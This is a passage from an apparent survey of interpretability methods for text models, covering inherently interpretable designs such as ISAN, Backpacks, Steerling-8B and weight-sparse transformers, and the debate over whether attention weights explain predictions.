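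A selector cannot adapt to a predictor's errors if developers train the two separately. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* introduced FRESH, which trains the selector first and then the predictor. With FRESH, the accuracy of guessing from positions on AG News fell to 35 percent, still well above chance. On medical trial reports with three possible answers, it was 39 percent for FRESH and 33 percent, no better than chance, for Lei and colleagues' method. Separate training therefore does not reliably remove the information in the positions.

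A rationale can mislead even when the selector uses no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to label the review negative too. The predictor did use "disappointed", and the word is a reasonable basis for a negative label, but the decision depended on "Iran", which the rationale doesn't show.

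Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy reorders the steps. The predictor first classifies the full text, a selector then looks for words that support this decision, and a final step checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words. The explanation cannot lower the model's accuracy, because the prediction comes first. However, this loses the original guarantee, because the predictor has received every word.

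### Recurrent networks without nonlinear updates

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinear functions from the recurrence. Their network, the ISAN, has a separate matrix $W_x$ and vector $b_x$ for every possible token $x$. Each token selects its own pair, which updates the hidden state:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

Applying the update three times gives

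$$h_3 = W_{x_3} W_{x_2} W_{x_1} h_0 + W_{x_3} W_{x_2} b_{x_1} + W_{x_3} b_{x_2} + b_{x_3}.$$

The state is a sum with one term for the learned starting state $h_0$ and one for each token. A linear output layer $W_{ro}$ preserves the sum, so token $s$ contributes exactly

$$\kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\, W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}$$

to the output scores at step $t$. These contributions, the contribution of $h_0$ and the output layer's constant add up to the scores. An ordinary recurrent network has no such formula, because $\tanh(a + b)$ is not $\tanh(a) + \tanh(b)$, and the effect of one token depends on the state that earlier tokens have produced. In the ISAN, $\kappa_s^t$ depends on token $s$ and on the tokens after it, but not on those before it.

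Foerster and colleagues trained the network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. After "annual reve", the likely continuations are "revenue" and "reverse". The contributions of "reve" alone favour r, but adding those of "annual" makes n the most likely next letter. The researchers also measured the loss after discarding all but the most recent contributions. Predictions improved quickly as the retained history grew from zero to about ten characters, and hardly at all after that.

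A token's exact contribution can still differ from the effect of deleting it. Suppose a network has a one-number state that starts at 0, "great" has $W = 1$ and $b = 2$, and "not" has $W = -1$ and $b = 0$. After "great", the state is 2, and a sarcastic "not" then changes it to −2. The formula gives "great" a contribution of −2 and "not" a contribution of 0, but without "not" the result would be +2. Each token multiplies the existing state by $W$ and then adds $b$, but the formula counts only the addition as that token's contribution. LRP's signal-takes-all rule treats gates in the same way. In the ISAN, however, a person can inspect the matrix for "not" and find the reversal there.

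On short alphabets the design cost little. The table shows the loss on the Wikipedia text in bits per character, where lower is better.

| Parameters, at most | LSTM | ISAN |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 320,000 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 1,280,000 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

A fully linear network without token-dependent matrices had a loss of 3.1, so nearly all of the ISAN's ability comes from switching matrices with each token. The ISAN did worse than the LSTM on the Billion Word Benchmark, a larger and more varied set of text, where its best loss was 1.36 with 41 million parameters and the LSTM's was 1.1 with 44 million. It also did worse than the LSTM when Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as tokens.

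The main obstacle is vocabulary size. The network for Wikipedia text had 216 hidden units, so each character's matrix contained $216^2 = 46{,}656$ parameters. The matrices for the 27 characters made up almost all of the network's 1.27 million parameters. With the same number of hidden units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the network would need about 2.3 billion.

### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, kept the vectors simple and let a complex network compute only the weights, as RETAIN does. A Backpack learns several sense vectors for each word, and these are the same in every sentence. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applied the design to Chinese characters, writes the representation at position $i$ as

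$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell,$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ are never negative. The score for a possible next word $y$ is the dot product of $o_i$ with that word's output vector $E_y$. Each sense of each earlier word therefore adds exactly $\alpha_{\ell i j}\, (E_y \cdot C(x_j)_\ell)$ to the score.

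This removes one objection to attention maps. In a BiLSTM classifier, the hidden state at "film" may carry information from "dull", but the sense vectors of "film" cannot. A person can also read a sense vector by listing the words whose scores it raises most. The weights remain opaque, because the network that computes them uses the whole context. A word can change the prediction by changing the weights on other words, an effect that its own terms in the sum do not include.

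Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack with 170 million parameters that matched the loss of GPT-2 small, an ordinary transformer with 124 million. At that size, the design therefore required about 37 percent more parameters for the same loss. As well as inspecting the sense vectors, they edited them to move generated text towards a chosen topic. They also traced one source of gender bias to a particular sense vector, which they could then suppress throughout the model.

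### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts from concepts that people can name instead of from individual words. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present, such as "weak plot" or "good acting" in a film review, and a later part, usually linear, computes the output from those estimates. A reader can check how the estimates are combined but not how the network derived them from the text.

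Early concept bottleneck models needed people to label the concepts in every training example. Text Bottleneck Models, which adapt the design to text classification, instead use GPT-4 to label the concepts and then fit a linear predictor to the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removed the need for GPT-4 labels, which made it possible to train on classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples. It also extended the design from classification to text generation.

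The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, meaning that it learns to restore hidden tokens and writes text by filling in blocks of blanks. A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the module divides the transformer's final hidden state $h$ into three parts,

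$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the residual. At most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active at once, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

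The parts of this sum would add up to $h$ for any concept vectors the designers chose, because the residual is defined as what the concepts leave over. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concepts matter. The important questions are how large the residual is and whether each concept corresponds to its label.

To measure the residual, Guide Labs calculated the concepts' share of the total size of the contributions on held-out text. The concepts, including discovered ones that come without a human description, accounted for about 88 percent after the main training and 89 percent after instruction tuning. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, comparison models trained without a residual lost enough capability that the company kept the residual in the final design.

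The labels are harder to verify. A vector labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which researchers call concept leakage. Its contribution would then be numerically correct but incompletely described, much as a Trojan rationale contains more information than its words suggest. The linear output layer ensures that an active concept changes the scores, but not that the change is related to the label. A forum comment on *Steerling-8B* is therefore only partly right to object that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

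In one test of the labels, a language model rated how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Steering is a more direct test. If a vector represents a concept, adding it to the hidden states should produce text about that concept. Guide Labs tried this with 72 concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
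|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering introduced the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. Before the further training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. They associate this failure with less frequent concepts. The further training included practice in responding to added concepts, so the improved scores partly measure how well the model learned the task being tested.

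Steerling-8B can also attribute its output to input tokens, but this attribution is less exact. It uses integrated gradients with the embedding of the blank as the baseline. Blanks appear throughout the model's training, which addresses the usual objection that the baseline is unfamiliar. However, the method also averages gradients at points between the embeddings of the blank and the real token, which the model never receives in training.

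How much the interpretable design reduces capability is difficult to judge from comparisons with other companies' models, which differ in data and training. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks for the base model and six open models, along with each model's training compute relative to Steerling-8B.

| Model | Relative compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
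| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scored higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but ten points lower than LLaDA, another diffusion model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B as ahead of models trained with comparable compute, which is therefore not true of LLaDA. The gap between the two models widened after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks and LLaDA averaged 54.7.

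Guide Labs isolated the concept module's effect better by training pairs of small models, with and without the module, on the same data over a thousandfold range of compute. It concluded that the module imposes a small penalty that stays constant as models scale. The smallest pairs are a poor guide to larger models because the concept library has a fixed size, taking up about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs did not report an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so its claim about large models is an extrapolation.

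### Weight-sparse transformers

In RETAIN, Backpacks and Steerling-8B, the final sum is readable, but the networks that compute the weights in that sum are not. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the internal computation readable too in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

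They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do it. They removed every other component by fixing its activation at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

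The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer computes one signal for whether a token is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where that signal determines the closing mark. An attention map of this head would show where it finds the opening mark, but not that it copies the mark's type.

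Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token, so it averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The first head's attention map would be almost uniform, which would suggest that no token mattered, even though the circuit relies on the average this head computes. This explanation implies that a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors, and Gao and colleagues found that the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

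This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because it correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs. But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some components in the more complex circuits also serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues accept that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

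*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. It tested a sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce competitive large models. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated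 that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

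## Does attention agree with other measures of importance?

If an attention map is a faithful explanation, the tokens with the highest weights should also be important by other measures. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019 by comparing attention weights with gradients and the effects of deleting words.

### Comparing rankings

They trained models on seven tasks with two labels each, such as positive or negative for IMDb reviews, hockey or baseball for 20 Newsgroups posts, and acute or chronic anaemia for hospital discharge summaries. In other tasks, the model answered questions about a passage or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Average input length ranged from 8 tokens to about 2,200.

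For each task, they compared the standard BiLSTM classifier with an averaging model, whose encoder passes each token's embedding separately through one small layer, so each hidden state carries information only about its own token. The averaging model classified text about as well as the BiLSTM but was markedly worse at answering questions.

Jain and Wallace's gradient score for a token is the absolute value of gradient times input. A small change to a token would normally change the attention weights too, but they held the weights fixed while taking the gradient. This let them estimate how far the output would move if the token changed slightly but kept its original attention weight. To measure the effect of deletion, they removed the token, reran the model with newly computed weights, and recorded how much the output probabilities changed.

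They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both measures put the two tokens in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $n$ tokens and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Take the four-token review "a dull tedious film":

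| Token | Attention weight | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| dull | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| tedious | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.20 |

There are six pairs. The measures disagree only about "tedious" and "film", so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$.

The next table gives the average tau between attention and each importance score for some of the tasks. A range shows the averages for different classes.

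| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, deletion | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the averaging model on the same reviews, the figure is about 82 percent. On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention did little better than chance. Nearly all the correlations on IMDb were statistically significant, but that is little evidence of their strength, because an average review has 179 tokens and therefore 15,931 pairs, and with that many pairs even weak agreement is unlikely to be due to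 chance.

The averaging model's high figures follow partly from its structure. When the attention weights are fixed and each hidden state depends on a single token, a token's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by another factor, so the two are necessarily related. The deletion results do not have this problem, and the averaging model's tau was also higher than the BiLSTM's there, by about 0.375 on average. The type of encoder therefore makes a large difference.

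### Is rank correlation a fair test?

Jain and Wallace accepted that gradients and deletion are not the ground truth about importance, and that any threshold for a good enough correlation is subjective. They replied that gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI was the only exception.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with newer methods, and their results support Jain and Wallace. They used LIME, integrated gradients, two versions of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. On the BiLSTM, average tau was 0.43 among these methods and 0.18 between them and attention. Some of the agreement among the methods is expected because several of them are related. But LIME does not use gradients,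 and on IMDb its tau with integrated gradients was still 0.65, while attention's tau with either was about 0.2.

For DistilBERT, a small transformer, however, the other methods agreed less with one another (an average tau of 0.11) than with a score that combines attention weights across layers (0.17). If low agreement disqualified attention, it would disqualify the other methods too. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop grading explanations by agreement, because several different word rankings may faithfully explain the same prediction. When two words contradict each other, for example, it is unclear which should rank higher.

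Their objection is strongest where the comparison methods disagree among themselves. On SNLI, even with the BiLSTM, integrated gradients had a tau of 0.26 with attention and 0.27 with LIME, so attention was no more of an outlier than LIME. For single texts and a BiLSTM, the other methods seem to capture something in common that attention misses, though how closely they agree varies between studies. On IMDb, Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, found 0.28 with the same BiLSTM design but different word embeddings.

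Unimportant tokens also distort tau, which counts every pair equally, including pairs of words that hardly affect the output and whose order is close to random. Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One imaginary method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01. A reader would call the two maps the same, but tau is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 pairs are discordant.

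They recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks and is 0.99 in this example. It has the opposite weakness, because one dominant token can largely determine it.

Jain and Wallace had anticipated the problem of noise. They argued that it should lower the correlation between gradients and deletion just as much and should also affect the averaging model, but neither correlation was as low as the BiLSTM's correlations with attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, also calculated Pearson correlations and obtained similar results, so changing the statistic does not improve attention's results either. Noise may therefore explain why the correlations are low in absolute terms, but not why attention's are lower than the others.

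Attention may agree with other measures about the few most important tokens and disagree only about the rest. Readers of an attention map mostly notice the brightest words. In the four-token example, tau would still be 0.67 if the measures disagreed about the order of "a" and "film" instead of "tedious" and "film", but a reader would care less. In a negative review shown by Jain and Wallace, the BiLSTM gives its highest weight to "waste" in "what a waste of time", which looks like a good choice, yet tau between attention and gradients is only 0.29. In a DistilBERT example from Neely and colleagues, almost every method highlights the word "technically", but average tau is 0.01.

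Jain and Wallace acknowledged this possibility but saw no principled way to decide how many top tokens to compare. Neely and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people check whether explanations match their intuitions about the task. That would test the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness. A more direct approach is to remove the items with the highest weights and see what the model does.

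### Erasing hidden states inside the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the importance of attention weights without changing the text. They ran the encoder as usual, set one or more attention weights to zero, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 again. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

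In the toy review "a dull film", the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the output scores of the hidden states are 0.5, −2 and −0.5. Setting the weight on "dull" to zero and renormalizing gives weights of 0.25 for "a" and 0.75 for "film". The weighted sum rises from −1.30 to −0.25, and the probability of a positive review rises from 0.21 to 0.44. Removing the most heavily weighted state has a large effect, but the decision stays negative unless the weight on "film" is also set to zero.

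Serrano and Smith trained 24 models to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Half were hierarchical networks, whose final attention layer weights whole sentences, and half had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of each model.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first compared the effect of erasing the item with the highest attention weight to that of erasing another item chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. This counts in favour of attention. However, even when the top weight was 0.4 higher than the random one, the two erasures often had nearly the same effect.

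Erasing the top item also usually left the decision unchanged. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, it changed the decision for only about 9 to 14 percent of test documents, depending on the dataset, even though the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. An unchanged decision therefore does not prove that the erased sentence was unimportant.

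To allow for redundancy, they erased items from the top of a ranking down until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Finding the smallest set would mean trying every combination, so they compared attention with three other rankings instead. One was random, one used the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one used that gradient multiplied by the weight.

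Erasing inputs in order of attention usually changed the decision sooner than erasing them in random order. In all 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient did better than attention, changing the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents. In ten of those models, gradients needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test documents. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

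The toy classifier suggests one reason gradients do better. The gradient with respect to an attention weight depends on the hidden state's output score, including its sign, which the weight itself does not contain. A state can have a high weight and an output score that counts against the decision, so that erasing it strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that their test defines importance by the model's final choice, and that high weights might instead mark the states that push hardest towards any class. Attention might have done better by that definition, but a map that mixes evidence for and against a decision is hard to use to explain it.

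Erasing only the item ranked first by gradient changed fewer decisions than erasing only the item ranked first by attention in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient ranking's advantage must therefore have come mainly from documents that needed several erasures. This partly supports the idea that attention is reliable at the very top of the ranking. But erasing the item ranked first by the product of gradient and attention weight changed more decisions than erasing attention's top item in all 24 models, so attention alone was not the best guide even to the top item.

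Under all the rankings, models with a recurrent encoder and attention over words often kept the same decision until most of the hidden states had been erased, even though the texts could be hundreds of words long. An attention map of such a text typically highlights only a few words, because the softmax makes most weights tiny. The model could often reach the same decision without those words, so the map can mislead readers who take them to be the reason for it.

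### Hidden states and tokens

Serrano and Smith described their test as a low bar. It checks only whether an attention weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it multiplies. Reading an attention map as a measure of token importance also means assuming that each hidden state represents its own token. But setting the weight on "dull" to zero doesn't remove what the encoder has already carried from that word into the hidden state at "film". Jain and Wallace's deletion test measures a token's full effect on the output, so attention could pass Serrano and Smith's test and still fail Jain and Wallace's.

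Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, also studied hidden states and reported a more favourable result. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They sorted the hidden states of each text by attention weight, then pooled all the top-ranked states in the test set, all the second-ranked states, and so on. For each pool, they estimated the mutual information between the states and the model's outputs. They then compared the pools' order by attention with their order by mutual information, using a version of tau that gives more weight to the top ranks. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, tau averaged 0.92. Agreement varied with the type of attention, averaging 0.80 over all encoders for additive attention and 0.45 for scaled dot-product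 attention.

This figure is not comparable with Jain and Wallace's 0.37. Pooling takes an average over the whole test set, so a tau of 0.92 does not show that the top-ranked state matters most in any particular review. A state can also contain information about the output without the model relying on it, especially when neighbouring states contain the same information. Wen and colleagues note that they did not connect the hidden states to the input tokens. They also found attention unreliable when the weights were close together, so comparing two similar shades on an attention map can mislead.

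### Masking tests in 2026

Researchers still use erasure to support claims about attention. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) introduced a model that forecasts irregular time series, such as the measurements of patients in intensive care. For each variable, such as heart rate or blood sodium, the model keeps the latest value, the time since that value and the recent slope. Its attention layers then weight the variables. Each variable's representation contains only that variable's data, so the model avoids the mixing that occurs in a BiLSTM.

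Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the attention weights on Physionet, an intensive-care dataset with 37 variables. They set the three highest weights to zero, rescaled the others and measured the change in squared error. The error rose by 0.0417, from a baseline of about 0.0023. Setting the three lowest weights to zero changed the error by about −0.00001. They concluded that the weights are faithful to the model's predictions.

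The result shows that the model depends on the high-weight variables, at least as a group. The comparison with the lowest weights adds little, because removing a weight already close to zero can hardly change a weighted average. The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. In one forecast of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the top three variables had about 91 percent of the attention, so masking them multiplies every remaining weight by about 11. Such weights may never have occurred in training. With the top three masked, the model's error was about four times that of the worst of the 13 competing models, which suggests that masking did more than withhold information.

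The average also hides large differences between variables. Masking the top three raised the error for oxygen saturation about 130-fold, but raised the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, by only 19 percent. A doctor would therefore have more reason to rely on the weights for some forecasts than for others.

Even where the weights pass the test, they leave out much of the explanation. The model adds the output of its attention layers to the variable's last observed value, and that value bypasses attention. In the creatinine example, the last value was 8.89 and the forecast was 9.34, so attention accounted for only 0.45. The weights also depend on the times of the measurements but not on the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement schedule would get identical weights for the same forecast, even if one had normal results and the other was critically ill.

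Joshi and Hauskrecht did not report a comparison with randomly chosen variables or with a gradient ranking. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting influenza, describes a test with a random control. The test masks the three most attended of 36 past weeks, three random weeks, or the three least attended, and is repeated with other numbers of weeks from 1 to 12. A random control can show whether attention picks out important weeks better than chance. Serrano and Smith's attention rankings usually passed that test, but the comparison with gradients revealed their weakness.

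## Do different attention maps with the same prediction refute the explanation?

Jain and Wallace also had a second argument, which does not compare attention with any other measure of importance. They took a trained model's prediction and tried to reach it again with quite different attention weights. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For many inputs, attention weights very different from the trained ones give nearly the same output.
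2. A map that gives the same output explains it as well as the original map does.
3. These maps hold different tokens responsible, and they cannot all be right.
4. So the original map does not explain the output.

Jain and Wallace's main example is a negative film review in which the BiLSTM gives its highest attention weight to "waste". The model outputs 0.01, a 1 percent probability that the review is positive. They kept the rest of the model fixed and found attention weights that highlight "was" instead and still produce an output of 0.01. They wrote that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible".

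### Measuring the differences

To test the first premise, they needed one measure for outputs and another for maps. For outputs they used total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|,$$

where $i$ runs over the classes. With two classes, this is simply the gap between the two probabilities for the positive class. Outputs of 0.80 and 0.79 are 0.01 apart.

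For maps they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2).$$

Here $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Identical maps have a JSD of 0. If two maps put their weight on separate tokens, each nonzero weight is twice the average at its position, so the JSD is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for texts of any length. In the toy review "a dull film", swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" (0.1 and 0.6) gives a JSD of 0.20. Moving 78 percent of the weight to tokens that had none gives about 0.4.

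### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace first kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The toy review's weights have only six possible orders, and the median change in its probability is about 0.14. For the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006.

Shuffling nearly equal attention weights would change little in any model, so "Attention is not Explanation" compares the median change in output with the largest weight in each text. For many texts with one dominant weight, shuffling the weights barely changed the output. These are the texts whose attention maps would most clearly suggest that a few words determined the prediction.

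They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original that barely change the output. For each text they looked for $k$ such distributions at once:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

subject to a change in output of at most $\epsilon$ for each one. The first sum pushes the new maps away from the original $\hat{\alpha}$, and the second pushes them away from one another. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. For question answering, where there are many possible answers and small changes add up, it was 0.05. Jain and Wallace reported the largest divergence they found for each text within the tolerance.

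For a large share of texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original attention map and a different map that gave the same prediction was close to its upper bound of 0.69. Such maps were only slightly harder to find when the original map had a high weight. The results were more favorable to attention when the encoder was a simple averaging model.

The main exception was the diabetes task, in which the model reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether the patient has been diagnosed with diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found only maps fairly similar to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different maps. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few tokens are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction changes sharply if attention moves off them. Records of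 patients without diabetes contain no such tokens.

The toy review behaves like a diabetic patient's record. Only the state at "dull" has a strongly negative output score, so that state must keep between 49 and 74 percent of the attention weight for the output to stay within 0.01 of its original value. A search could reach a divergence of at most about 0.13.

A real review gives the search much more room. With 179 tokens there are 179 weights, and fixing their sum and the output still leaves 177 of them free to vary, as long as none becomes negative. The tolerance adds more room when the model is confident, because it applies to the probability and not to the weighted sum behind it. An output of 0.01 may move anywhere between 0 and 0.02, which allows any weighted sum below about −3.9. The new weights in the "waste" review therefore only had to keep the weighted sum strongly negative, not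 reproduce its original value.

### Two replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections. The first, which challenges the second premise, is that a trained component computes the attention weights, so they aren't arbitrary. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for every text. Nobody had shown that any single model would produce the alternative maps, so there was no reason to treat them as equally good explanations.

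Their other objection is to the third premise. They argued that an attention map offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that "existence does not entail exclusivity". In a review that calls a film dull and badly acted, a map that highlights "dull" and one that highlights "badly acted" both point to real evidence.

Jain and Wallace, who revised their paper after an online exchange with Wiegreffe and Pinter, concede part of this. They accept that the attention component might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They maintain that a model should then highlight all of them, but allow that others might accept a map that shows only evidence sufficient for the prediction.

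Some of the alternative maps clearly do not offer a second good reason for the prediction. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reproduces a case from Jain and Wallace's question-answering data. The passage states that John and Sandra each travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention falls on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. The adversarial attention falls on "garden" in John's, and the output changes by 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find such cases surprising, since the hidden state at either "garden" naturally represents a garden. But only the original map gives a reason for the answer, while the adversarial map would be a reason to distrust the model.

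Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to replace the search over free weights. They used the BiLSTM classifier and six of the two-class datasets.

### Does the task need attention?

For the first test, they trained the same classifier with all attention weights fixed at equal values. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

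| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Attention barely improves performance on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

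This result weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from the news datasets, because changing the weights there would be expected to make little difference. But it doesn't support treating the words highlighted in those datasets' attention maps as explanations of the predictions. The uniform model was also trained separately, so its encoder could have learned to manage without selective weights. The comparison therefore shows that the task can be done without selective attention, but not how much the original model depends on its own weights.

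*SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) examined two attention models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Wang and colleagues fixed the attention weights at equal values during both training and evaluation, on three tasks, with ten random seeds per person. The mean score (accuracy on two tasks, AUC on the third) changed by at most 0.36 points. They add that this does not prove equivalence, and their widest confidence interval runs from −1.15 to +1.23 points.

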